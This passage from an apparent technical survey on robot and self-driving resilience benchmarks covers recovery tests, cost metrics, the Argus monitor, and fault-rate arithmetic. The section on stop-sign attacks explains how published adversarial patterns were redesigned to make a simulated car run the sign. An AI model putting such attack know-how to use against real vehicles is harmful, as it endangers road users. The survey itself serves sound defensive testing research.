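On LIBERO, this effect doesn't explain UnifoLM's poor result, because only five of the 200 states came from its own failures. On the 42 natural failures, UnifoLM and π0.5 perform about equally, at 59.5% and 58.1%. π0.5's lead comes from the states that Li and colleagues produced with random shifts (65.0% against 43.6%) or by hand (70.3% against 50.3%). The near tie on natural failures may be misleading, though, because π0.5 supplied 12 of them. Leaving out each policy's own failures gives about 69% for π0.5 and 58% for UnifoLM, but from only 30 and 37 states, which is too few to settle which policy recovers better from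 real mistakes. A fairer comparison would use many more natural failures, all from policies other than the two being compared.

### Retry, adapt or repair

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, use only natural failures. Six models attempted 130 LIBERO tasks, and a vision-language model then watched the videos, found the moment of failure and sorted the resulting states by what recovery would require. The researchers checked samples of its work. The benchmark has 2,178 states at four levels, shown here with the results of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the six models they tested:

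| Level | What the robot has to do | Success across four groups of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the failed action | 39% to 57% |
| 2 | Adjust the action, for example to an object that has shifted | 12% to 42% |
| 3 | Put the object right before continuing | 9% to 25% |
| 4 | Put right something else that now blocks the task | 0% to 9% |

No model got above 12.4% at level 4 on any group of tasks. The lower levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty. In one group, for instance, GR00T-N1.5 recovered from 7.4% of level 1 states and 13.2% of level 2 states.

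These scores are much lower than RoboRecover's, possibly because Liu and colleagues didn't filter out states that are nearly always fatal. Most of the models they tested also supplied the failures or are closely related to models that did. This overlap probably lowers the scores too, as it did on RoboTwin, but the main results don't separate a model's own failures from the rest.

Some of the hardest states may be nearly impossible to recover from. In RoboRecover, every state had at least two successful recoveries during screening, and a human operator recovered from 82% of a sample of 50 states. In LIBERO-Recover, human operators demonstrated recoveries from 413 states, but those states were used for training, not testing. All six models scored zero at level 4 on the largest group of tasks. Successful human recoveries from those level 4 test states would show that the zeros reflect the models'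 limitations rather than impossible states.

Liu and colleagues also score *recovery consistency*, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's recovery rates across tasks. This score is misleading without the recovery rate, because a model that never recovered would have a standard deviation of zero and a perfect consistency of 1. Cosmos-Predict2-Policy came first with 0.88, and they conclude that it recovers more stably, but it was also one of the weakest models, with a success rate of 7% to 31% at level 1.

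### Training for recovery

Training on disrupted states improves scores on similar states, but it may not make a robot more reliable in ordinary use. When Liu and colleagues added human recovery demonstrations to GR00T-N1.5's training, its average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, while its success rate from the normal start rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from the normal start fell slightly, from 97.1% to 96.6%, though it had little room to improve. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot in ordinary use must also notice that something has gone wrong. A test that starts just after the failure doesn't measure how soon the robot notices.

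RoboRecover's training states gave better results when Li and colleagues used them to build a separate monitor. π0.5 alone recovered in 64.4% of trials. The rate rose to 77.0% when the simulator went back 30 steps after the monitor detected trouble. That figure is probably too optimistic for real machines, because a real robot can move its arm back but can't undo a spill. In another version, the monitor switched to a second controller for 30 steps, which a real robot could do, and the rate was 75.5%.

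Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, tested a similar arrangement on real robots, with one policy for the task and another for recovery. A vision-language model monitors for problems, chooses a correction such as "push the stuck ring down", and compares the scene with the first camera images before the task policy restarts. If no recovery works, a person demonstrates one, and the demonstration becomes training data. Across four tasks, further training raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, and recovery skills raised it to 87.5%.

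The Recova experiments also measured how often a person had to help. On one task, that rate fell from 87.5% in the first round of training to zero in the fourth. Tracking this change is a small step towards measuring sustained adaptability. A recovery benchmark also needs this measure because a robot that relies on an operator could otherwise score as well as one that recovers alone.

### Counting the cost

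Two robots that both recover may need very different amounts of effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* measures this for language-model agents that plan household tasks in a simulator. Its *recovery cost* is, in simplified form,

C = (1/W) × Σ (τ_t / τ*_t) × g_t

The sum runs from the step at which the robot leaves its normal course to the step at which it returns to acceptable execution. τ_t is the duration of step t, and τ*_t is its normal duration. g_t combines the extra planning, movement, and risk or lost progress at that step, and W is the normal amount of work remaining. If a recovery takes five steps, each twice as long as normal and with g_t = 3, and W is 10, the cost is 5 × 2 × 3 / 10 = 3.

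The second score, *stability*, is the largest change in behaviour for a given change in conditions:

β = max |ℓ(changed run) − ℓ(original run)| / size of the change

where ℓ measures how erratically a run progresses. A low β is good, because it means that rewording an instruction, for example, has little effect.

*Stress capacity* is the highest stress λ, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which performance is still acceptable. To decide what is acceptable, the researchers divide each result by its required minimum, or the permitted maximum by the result if lower is better. A ratio of 1 just meets the requirement. The margin M(λ) is the average of the K lowest ratios minus 1, and

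λ* = the largest λ for which M(λ) ≥ 0

They ran ten methods on 400 tasks. Six of the results are:

| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost | β | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |

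Reflexion, in which a language model reviews its failures in words before trying again, and CoPAL, which corrects its plan using feedback, succeed about equally often, but Reflexion needs 4.8 times as many resources to recover. No method is best on every measure. InnerMono is the most stable but needs a lot of resources to recover, while AgentEvolver needs fairly few but tolerates the least stress.

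### What the cost leaves out

CoPAL had a low recovery cost but was slower overall than Reflexion, averaging 4,846 simulation steps against 4,390. Recovery cost covers only the period between leaving the normal course and returning to it, so a method that is slow throughout can still appear efficient.

A method that stops trying early can appear efficient too. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost of all ten methods but completes only 38.5% of its tasks. The formula requires a step at which the robot returns to acceptable execution, so the cost is undefined for a run that never recovers. If the average leaves out such runs, abandoning every difficult case would lower it. MAVFI's flight times have the same flaw because they include only successful flights. The published results don't show how much of ReAct's low cost comes from abandoned runs. Reporting the share of disruptions from which each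 method recovered, along with its recovery cost, would make this visible.

The stability score also relies on a language model as a judge, whose ratings of progress, efficiency and whether each action makes sense feed into the calculation of β. Since β helps determine stress capacity, a different judge could change that score too. Du and colleagues' work shows why a judge needs checking. They compared GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with human labels for 400 robot actions and found close agreement, but the model became much worse at identifying the type of failure when they withheld the stated purpose of each action. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* leaves the details of its judge to a code repository.

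Stress capacity depends on thresholds that the researchers choose. Suppose K is 2 and the two lowest ratios at some level of stress are 1.2 for progress and 0.75 for recovery cost, because the robot's recovery cost was 40 and the limit was 30. The margin is (1.2 + 0.75)/2 − 1 = −0.025, so the robot fails. If the limit were 35, the second ratio would be 0.875 and the margin 0.0375. The same robot would pass even though it still exceeded the limit, because averaging lets good progress make up for an excessive recovery cost. The researchers also define a stricter check for single runs, which uses only the lowest ratio.

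A robot can have a relatively high stress capacity without being useful. CycleVLA fails more than three quarters of its tasks, yet its stress capacity of 0.72 is higher than Reflexion's. A robot that performs poorly in all conditions may score well on this measure because its performance has little room to fall under stress.

Average recovery cost rose from 11.6 in undisturbed runs to 36.3 in disturbed ones, which is good evidence that the metrics detect disturbances. It is weaker evidence that they rank methods correctly.

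The researchers then made three changes to a planner, each meant to improve one aspect of resilience:

| Aim of the change | Recovery cost | Task completion under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper recovery | 59.1 → 33.7 | 0.887 → 0.819 |
| More stability | 51.0 → 43.0 | 0.903 → 0.750 |
| More tolerance of stress | 36.7 → 99.6 | 0.833 → 0.917 |

The first two changes lowered both the recovery cost and the completion rate, while the third raised completion and nearly tripled the cost. The researchers see a real trade-off between aspects of resilience, and there may well be one, but part of the pattern could come from how they measure cost. If the third change made the planner keep working on hard cases it used to abandon, those cases would now add to the measured cost, even though the household would be better off.

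### Finishing the task or stopping safely

Sometimes the right response to a disruption is to give up the task. A car that can no longer detect the road should slow down and stop, but a benchmark that counts only completed trips would score that as a failure. Suppose that after 100 disruptions one car finishes 70 trips, stops safely in 10 and crashes in 20, while another finishes 55, stops safely in 44 and crashes in 1. The first car has the higher rate of recovery success, but the second is much safer, so the tester needs to report completed trips, safe stops and crashes separately.

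Stopping is not always safe either, as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recognise in *ARGUS*. Their system, Argus, monitors the path planned by a car's driving software and predicts where the car and nearby road users will be over the next three seconds. It looks for three hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal, and *stalling*, when the car stands still without a valid reason. If a hazard persists, a simpler rule-based driver takes over. The original software regains control only after a run of checks without a hazard (20 in the setting that worked best).

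In one simulated case, an emergency vehicle ran a red light in the rain, and Argus brought the car to a full stop. In another, a parked vehicle partly blocked the lane. The original software, UniAD, stopped behind it and stayed there. Argus took over, steered around the vehicle and handed back control. Both cases count as successes for Argus, but an automatic emergency brake could have handled only the first. Wang and colleagues contrast their approach with such brakes, systems that call on a human driver, and systems that park the car somewhere safe. In a highly automated car, nobody may be ready to take the wheel, so the car itself has to handle the situation after it stops.

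On 220 short routes, adding Argus to UniAD raised the share of routes completed without a violation from 14.1% to 39.6%. Collisions fell from 10.66 to 4.90 per kilometre and stalls from 2.30 to 0.61. The car also got further, so the drop in collisions didn't come simply from stopping more often. Many collisions remained, however, and on 20 longer routes no version of any system completed a route without a violation.

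The average improvement of 150% in driving score that Wang and colleagues report is less informative. It averages a 54% gain on the short routes with a 247% gain on the long ones, where UniAD's score rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100. About 36% of the takeovers were unnecessary. Argus is designed to handle bad plans and does not cover sensor faults or control delays. It needs accurate information about the surroundings, so a failed camera could cause errors in both Argus and the software it monitors.

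For a robot arm, even switching off can do damage, because the arm may drop what it is carrying. *Failing Gracefully*, an undated and anonymous manuscript, presents FailBench, a simulator for measuring the harm that a failure causes. It lists 19 types of failure, including locked joints, drifting sensors, weak grip and loss of power. The expected harm at any moment is

Σ P(the robot or its load hits an object, given a failure) × severity

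summed over the parts of the robot, its load and the objects around it. A planner can use this to carry hot water a little further from a person, so that a failure does less damage if it happens. This is neither recovery nor a safe stop, but it limits the harm when neither is possible.

So far the method has had only a small test, in which an arm carried an object along four paths and sometimes dropped it. The path with the lowest predicted harm also had the lowest observed harm. But a path with slightly less predicted harm than another (0.347 against 0.363) was about eight times as harmful (3.33 against 0.40). Each path had only about 15 drops (60 runs with a 25% chance of a drop), so luck may explain part of the difference.

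## Whether component results predict system results, and how to combine them

An attack that hides a stop sign from an object detector is dangerous only if the car then fails to stop. Most researchers who publish such attacks haven't tested whether the car stops. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars, covers 63 attacks and defences. Researchers had tested 47 of them (74.6%) only on the component. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, only 7.4% had a whole-car test. In a similar review of drone security, every attack had a whole-system test.

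Few studies measure an attack's effect on the whole vehicle, partly because a real test vehicle costs about $250,000, according to Shen and colleagues, and adapting a simulator takes a lot of engineering work. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) started with 9,748 search results and ended with 21 such studies. Its selection was strict, so the true number is probably higher.

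Shen and colleagues tested three published stop-sign attacks in a simulator, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. One attack hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but the car ran the sign only at 10 miles per hour and stopped at every higher speed. The other two attacks never made the car run the sign.

### Why the car still stopped

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied the same problem in more detail. They printed full-size stop signs with the patterns from published attacks and filmed them along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4. They divided this distance into nine bands and measured how often a detector found the sign in each band. In the simulator, they then randomly dropped detections of a stop sign at the measured rates. The rest of the driving software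 ran normally, including a planner from Baidu's Apollo. Each attack had ten runs at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour:

| Attack | Detector | Component success (sign missed) | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The car stopped because of its *tracker*, a program that links detections from one frame to the next so that the car doesn't lose an object whenever the detector misses it once. The tracker registers an object after a few detections in a row and deletes it only after R misses in a row. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the chance that it misses R particular frames in a row is

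p^R

With p = 0.5 and R = 6, the setting that Wang and colleagues take from Apollo, this probability is 1.6%. With R = 40, which they take from a research paper, it is about one in a trillion, and even with a miss rate of 98% it is only 45%.

The tracker also registered the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away under the SIB attack.

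The component scores also make the attacks look more effective than they were. The 71.2% for RP2 is an unweighted average over the nine distance bands, and YOLOv2 can't detect even a clean sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same calculation, a clean sign would have an "attack success" of 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

### How far the zero carries

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that none of the earlier attacks they tested affects the whole car is too strong. In their further tests, which varied the tracker settings and the braking, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18% of runs on average at 35 miles per hour. With Apollo's tracker settings, the violation rate was 20% under gentle braking (3.4 metres per second squared) and zero under hard braking (6.0). Braking distance is v²/2a, so a gently braking car has to start braking about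 36 metres from the sign instead of 20. The attack hid the sign in every frame at 35 to 40 metres, but in only 12% of frames at 20 to 25 metres.

An older attack on pedestrian detection, a T-shirt with a printed pattern, did much more harm. Its designers had tested it only on detectors, but in simulated runs it led to a collision with the pedestrian about 47% of the time.

Dropping detections at random may also have made the stop-sign attacks look weaker than they are. Neighbouring video frames are similar, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The tracker deletes an object after a long run of misses, and independent random drops break up these runs. Ten runs without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

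### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks, RP2 and FTE, with two changes. The first concerns the size of the sign in the image. A sign of height L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels tall, where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at a constant speed v while the camera takes η frames a second, the number of frames in which the sign is smaller than s is

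F(s) = (η/v) × (D₀ − fL/s)

and the number of frames at each size is the derivative,

F′(s) = ηfL/(vs²)

The camera records a sign at a height of 30 pixels four times as often as at 60. Wang and colleagues trained their patterns on this realistic mixture of sizes, whereas earlier attackers had trained theirs on all sizes equally often.

The second change limits training to distances between the point where the detector would first find a clean sign and the point where the car has to start braking. Any closer, and the car can't stop in time even if the detector finds the sign.

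On average, the first change alone raised the violation rate from zero to 20%, the second alone raised it to 28%, and both together raised it to about 70%. These averages cover six combinations of attack and speed. Wang and colleagues left out three others because the car ran the sign even when it was clean. For one of the six, they had to adjust the training further to get any violations.

| Attack and detector | Component success, all distances | Component success, distances that matter | Average violation rate |
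|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 70% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 63% |

The original RP2 attack had a higher overall component score (71.2%) than the redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv5 (62.3%), yet RP2 caused no violations while FTE caused many. Scoring only the distances that matter ranks them correctly, with 33.1% for RP2 and 57.4% for FTE. This comparison is rough because the detectors differ, but it suggests that the usual component score failed to predict violations largely because it averaged over the wrong frames.

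Later researchers mostly cite the first half of the result. For example, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives the failure of the original attacks as a central reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware. The second half matters just as much to a carmaker, because an attack that fails against the whole car today may succeed after a redesign.

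### Steering networks that pass offline and fail on the road

Component scores exaggerated the danger in the stop-sign tests, but component tests can also miss danger in networks that steer a car directly. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of three networks that compute a steering angle from a front-camera image. The offline test gave each network stored images from a simulator and measured its average steering-angle error. The online test had the network steer a simulated car and measured the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane.

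To compare the two scores, Ul Haq and colleagues needed equivalent pass marks. They allowed the car to stray about one metre. At 30 kilometres per hour, a steering error of 2.5 degrees takes a car about that far sideways in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. So they passed a network offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. These are the results for 90 scenarios, added up over the three networks:

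| | Safe online | Unsafe online |
|---|---|---|
| Passed offline | 44 | 150 |
| Failed offline | 2 | 74 |

The offline and online tests disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for the three networks, and in nearly all of these the car passed only the offline test. Of the 194 cases that passed offline, 77% were unsafe online, compared with 83% of all 270 cases, so an offline pass was weak evidence of safety. An offline failure was much more informative, since 74 of the 76 failures were also unsafe online. In the other two, the road was too short for the car to stray further.

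In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane because small errors in the same direction add up. Ul Haq's group had already found this with two of the networks in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The reasoning behind the pass mark implies that a steady error of one degree moves the car 1.5 metres sideways in about ten seconds.

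Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scores, because the average error can be small even when the error at one moment is large. The networks also drove poorly, and at least 80% of their scenarios were unsafe. Results might agree more closely for a better network.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the offline test could reliably replace the online test. They used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, but found no conditions in which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%.

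### Better offline scores

A test on stored data can cover more than one network. *AD²* (2026) distinguishes tests of a single model on recorded data, tests of the complete driving system on recorded data, and closed-loop tests. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, belongs to the middle group. It takes the path that a driving system plans for the next four seconds and checks it against recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car. Its score is

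NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the road. TTC measures whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so an at-fault crash in the planned path reduces the score to zero.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch, 2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. For eight driving systems, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, where 1 means both benchmarks put the systems in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Of the 28 possible pairs of systems, 25 were in the same order on both benchmarks.

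An older offline score, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, was a much worse predictor. A smaller distance should mean better driving, so a perfect correlation would be −1. The Bosch team reports −0.36 for seven systems, though the figures in its table give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from chance.

SafeDrive had the best collision score in NAVSIM and ranked third overall, but only fifth in closed-loop driving. The cause of this drop is still unknown. The Bosch team suggests that SafeDrive is too cautious and loses points for driving slowly, but the team's own figures don't fit that explanation well. SafeDrive had a higher progress score (84.3) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), the two systems that overtook it. The team also states that the scoring rules behind these results count slow driving separately.

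The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it comes from only eight systems with different sensors and training, and a single system's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs. The team also cites Waymo research in which offline error predicted closed-loop failures well within one family of networks but not across families. Offline scores may therefore be most useful for comparing versions of the same system. A more important limitation for resilience is that all eight systems were tested without disturbances, so the offline score may not rank them correctly when their cameras are failing.

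*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from August 2026, gives several reasons why offline and closed-loop tests disagree. An offline test scores the system in situations an expert driver got into, rather than those the system's own driving would lead to. It may penalise a good alternative to what the expert did, and the other traffic doesn't react to the system. Closed-loop scores have a weakness too, since they depend on details of the controller and the simulator. The survey sensibly recommends at least one test on recorded real driving and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

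### Two levels of measurement

The stop-sign and steering results differ because a tracker masks most of the detector's misses, while the steering network's errors go straight to the wheels and accumulate. The drone experiments fit this pattern too, since faults in mapping did little harm and faults in planning and control did more. No fixed conversion from component scores to system scores can therefore work for both the detector and the steering network.

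Wan and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a resilience benchmark should measure at two levels. An "inner-kernel" score measures one component, or kernel, which is a single program in the robot's software, such as the one that builds the map. An "intra-kernel" score measures the whole machine end to end, although its name also seems to mean "inside the kernel".

They also say the two levels need scores that engineers can combine, but don't give a method. Their objection to adding up component scores holds for raw scores, but adding can work if each component's contribution accounts for the chance that its errors harm the mission.

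### Adding up mission failures

For each component i, let λ_i be the number of faults per million hours, p_i the probability that a fault reaches the component's output, and q_i the probability that the resulting output error makes the mission fail. The expected number of mission failures per million hours is then

Λ = Σ λ_i × p_i × q_i

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Perception | Control |
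|---|---|---|
| Faults per million hours (λ) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Probability of reaching the output (p) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Output errors per million hours (λ × p) | 200 | 40 |
| Probability of mission failure (q) | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Mission failures per million hours | 2 | 12 |

Control causes six times as many mission failures as perception. A component test doesn't show this because it gives only the figures down to the third row, where perception looks five times as bad as control. An engineer who can halve the faults in only one of them would prevent six mission failures per million hours by choosing control, but only one by choosing perception.

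Fault rates have to come from records of working machines or from laboratory measurements of the hardware. Component-level fault injection gives p. The tester finds q by putting wrong outputs into the complete machine and counting failed missions, much as Wang and colleagues did when they dropped stop-sign detections in the simulator.

Measuring a small q takes many runs. If q is about 0.01, the tester needs some 10,000 runs to see 100 failures, which gives a margin of error of about 20% of the estimate. At four minutes per drone mission, that is 28 days of simulation. Waiting for natural faults would take far longer, since perception in this example causes one mission failure every 500,000 hours.

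A single q for each component can also hide differences between errors. Suppose 196 of the 200 perception errors are single-frame misses, which never cause a mission failure, and four are long runs of misses, half of which cause one. This gives the same two failures as before. A new detector halves the single-frame misses to 98 but doubles the long runs to eight. It makes 106 errors instead of 200, so its component score is much better, but it causes four mission failures instead of two. The tester can avoid this problem by giving each type of error its own p and q.

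"Mission failure" also needs a definition. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts whole-car scores into safety (such as collisions), functionality (such as how much of the route the car completes) and etiquette (such as average acceleration). Each kind of failure needs its own q and its own sum.

### Where the sum goes wrong

The formula assumes that faults occur one at a time and independently. Suppose a drone has two height sensors, each of which fails on one flight in 1,000, and the drone crashes only if both fail. Tests with one fault at a time give q = 0 for both sensors, so the sum predicts no crashes. If the failures are independent, the true rate is one crash in a million flights. But if the sensors share a power supply that fails on one flight in 10,000, the crash rate is at least 100 times as high. The PX4 bug that appeared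 only when two sensors failed together is a real example of a failure that single-fault tests miss. Pairs of components that share a power supply or a processor, or that operate in the same fog, need to be tested with both failing together.

Because of feedback, one bad command makes the next more likely, so p and q change during a run. A tester who corrupts one output and then restores the correct value misses this effect. Testers have to measure q in closed-loop runs where the error lasts as long as it would in reality.

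Recovery can change which component causes the most failures. Suppose engineers add a monitor to the invented machine, and it catches 90% of the control errors in time. Control's q drops from 0.3 to 0.03, and its contribution drops from 12 failures to 1.2. Perception, which contributes two, is now the larger problem, but an engineer using the old values of q would keep working on control.

Attackers are the most serious exception. Because they choose the fault, λ has no natural value, and the relevant figure is the highest probability of mission failure among all the changes that the threat model allows. An attacker may also try again. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, ten attempts succeed at least once with a probability of

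1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

Attackers raised the car's violation rate from zero to about 70% by choosing better patterns for the stop signs, though the car's software was the same. Testers should therefore report results for accidental faults and attacks separately rather than add them together.

### Contracts, weighted scores and selection

The sum is one way to connect component results to system results, and there are at least three others. One is a *component contract*, which states what a component guarantees about its output when its input meets certain conditions. Apollo's tracker registers an object after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row, so a contract for the detector might be: "In daylight, the detector finds a stop sign in four frames in a row before the car has to brake, and after that it never misses six in a row." Any detector that meets this contract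 gives the planner what it needs, so engineers can replace one such detector with another without repeating every driving test.

Nobody can guarantee that a learned detector will meet its contract, so testers can only estimate how often it breaks it. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite earlier research that found safety requirements for a whole system were not linked to performance guarantees for its components, particularly in perception. A contract can also leave out something important. The 2.5-degree pass mark for the steering networks works like a contract, since it follows from how far the car may stray. But it limits only the average size of the error, not how long an error lasts, and 150 of the 194 cases that met it were unsafe.

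*Task-weighted scores* keep the component test but weight errors by how much they matter to the task. The simplest version ignores frames in which an error can't affect the outcome, as the stop-sign score does by counting only the distances that matter. A more elaborate version runs the planner twice, once with the true object positions and once with the detector's output, and scores the difference between the two plans. These scores take little compute and, judging by the stop-sign results, are much better than plain averages. But the weights are valid only for one planner, one set of brakes and one speed. The scores also miss errors that build up over time, because the test is still open-loop.

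The third option is to use component tests only to choose which end-to-end tests to run. DriveFI and two-phase injection both work roughly like this, since each uses a calculation that takes little compute to pick a small number of faults for full simulation. How many driving tests this avoids depends on the component. If a steering network fails offline, a developer can reject it without a driving test, because such a network almost always fails online too. But a stop-sign attack that fools the detector still needs a driving test, because the tracker may mask its effect.

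Selection is the best of the three methods for a safety claim because the final score comes from the whole machine. If the component test selects harmless cases, the tester only loses some time, but the tester may never notice if it leaves out dangerous ones. Some of the end-to-end runs should therefore be a random sample of the cases that the component test classified as harmless. Weighted scores are more useful for everyday comparisons between versions of a detector, and contracts suit parts whose behaviour engineers can prove, such as a tracker with fixed rules.

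### Conditions for combining results

A tester who wants to predict mission failures from component results needs to meet five conditions:

1. Both tests use the same definition of an error. A miss rate per frame doesn't fit a q that someone measured for six misses in a row.
2. Both tests cover the same speeds, distances and weather, and the end-to-end test uses the software and brakes of the machine in question. A change in braking alone moved the FTE attack from no violations to 20%.
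3. The end-to-end test is closed-loop, and the error lasts as long as the real fault would.
4. Faults are rare and independent, or the tester has measured the important combinations separately.
5. The tester checks the prediction against whole-machine runs that played no part in estimating p and q.

The last condition is the easiest to skip and the most informative. In the invented example, a random control fault should cause mission failure with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the tester injects 1,000 such faults into the complete machine, about 120 missions should fail, and chance alone would rarely move that number outside 100 to 140. If 200 missions fail, the model is missing something. For example, the faults may also delay the controller's commands, and a test that checks only whether the commands are correct would not detect the delay.

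## What resilience costs in accuracy, speed and energy

Once engineers know which faults make a mission fail, they can protect the machine against them, but every protection has a drawback. A spare computer adds weight and uses power, checking results takes time, and training a network to withstand attacks may make it worse at its normal job. A suite such as RobotPerf, which measures latency and power, would record these drawbacks but not whether the machine survives more faults. A test that counts only survived faults would miss a drone that survives every flipped bit but runs out of battery on the way home. Testers therefore need to take both kinds of measurement on the same machine and the same mission.

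### Spare computers on a small drone

In *modular redundancy*, two or more copies of the hardware run the same software. If there are only two copies and they disagree, the system can detect the fault but can't identify which copy is wrong. A third copy lets it take a majority vote and keep running.

In their 2022 survey, Wan and colleagues calculated how redundant computers affect a DJI Spark, a very small drone. Extra computers produce more heat and need more cooling, and the added weight makes the drone less agile, so it must fly more slowly to stop in time. Duplicating the computer lowers the safe speed by 21.3%, so the same route takes 1/(1 − 0.213) = 1.27 times as long. With three computers it takes 1.89 times as long, which implies that the safe speed drops by about 47%.

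The formula for the delivery drone's top safe speed gives an idea of how much agility this represents. If the computing delay is negligible, the formula reduces to

v_max = √(2d × a_max)

so a 21.3% loss of speed requires a 38% loss of acceleration, and a 47% loss of speed requires a 72% loss. With a longer delay, acceleration would have to fall even further to have the same effect.

If a round trip uses 60% of the battery with one computer, it would need 113% with three, even if the drone drew no extra power. The drone would then tolerate a faulty computer but could not complete the trip. These figures come from a performance model, not test flights.

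### When redundancy is affordable

The cost varies greatly between machines. Hsiao and colleagues used a similar model to compare triplicated computing with their own software-based fault detection, which adds almost no delay. Triplication made flights 1.91 times as long on the Spark but only 1.06 times as long on the drone from AirSim, a flight simulator. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, give figures for a drone in MAVBench and for a light electric road vehicle:

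| Machine | Effect of three computers instead of one |
|---|---|
| DJI Spark | Mission 1.89 times as long |
| Drone in MAVBench | Mission 1.02 times as long, 5% more energy |
| Light road vehicle | Same speed, 28% less driving time per charge |

The MAVBench drone needs about 560 watts to fly, so another 30 watts of computing makes little difference. The road vehicle doesn't slow down either, but its computers use a large share of its power. Its driving time is

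T = E / (P_drive + P_compute)

where E is the battery's energy. With 6 kilowatt-hours, 600 watts for driving and 175 for computing, the vehicle runs for 7.74 hours. Triplication raises the computing power to 473 watts and cuts the time to 5.59 hours.

The same 298 extra watts would matter much less in a full-sized car. If the car used 15 kilowatts for driving, the extra load would shorten its driving time by only about 2%, though its computers would probably use more power to begin with. Carmakers accept this extra power use, and Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, duplicates its entire processing logic. Redundancy is therefore usually easier to accommodate in a large vehicle, but size alone is a poor guide. An engineer also needs to know the machine's spare lifting capacity and the share of its power that goes to computing.

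### Saving energy by lowering the voltage

Engineers can also do the opposite and accept more errors to save energy. A chip's power use rises roughly with the square of its voltage, so going from 0.9 to 0.75 volts cuts it by about 31%. But at low voltage some memory cells fail and circuits slow down. If a calculation isn't finished when the chip's clock ticks, the chip passes on a result with wrong bits.

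Those errors can cancel out the energy saving by lengthening the flight. Wan and colleagues' tests with faulty memory had already linked high bit error rates to longer flights. The computer on the MAVBench drone uses 15 watts, so cutting its power by 31% saves less than 5 watts. If errors lengthen the drone's 108-second flight by one second, it uses more energy than it saved.

Lower voltage is more promising in robots that run large AI models. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that computing used over half the power of some four-legged robots. Most of the paper's own tests use JARVIS-1, a software agent that plays the game Minecraft. Its *planner*, a language model with almost 8 billion parameters, splits a job such as making a stone pickaxe into 5 to 20 subtasks. Its *controller*, a network less than a hundredth of that size, uses the game image to choose each action,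 often hundreds per subtask. A run counts as failed if the job isn't finished within 12,000 steps, and each condition had at least 100 runs.

Xie and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so they modeled only transient errors in calculations. They designed a chip and simulated the timing of its circuits to work out how often each bit of a result would be wrong at each voltage. The highest bits, which do the most damage when wrong, fail most often, because carries in an addition start at the lowest bit and reach the highest last. Their first round of tests used a simpler model, in which every bit is equally likely to flip, and both models gave similar trends.

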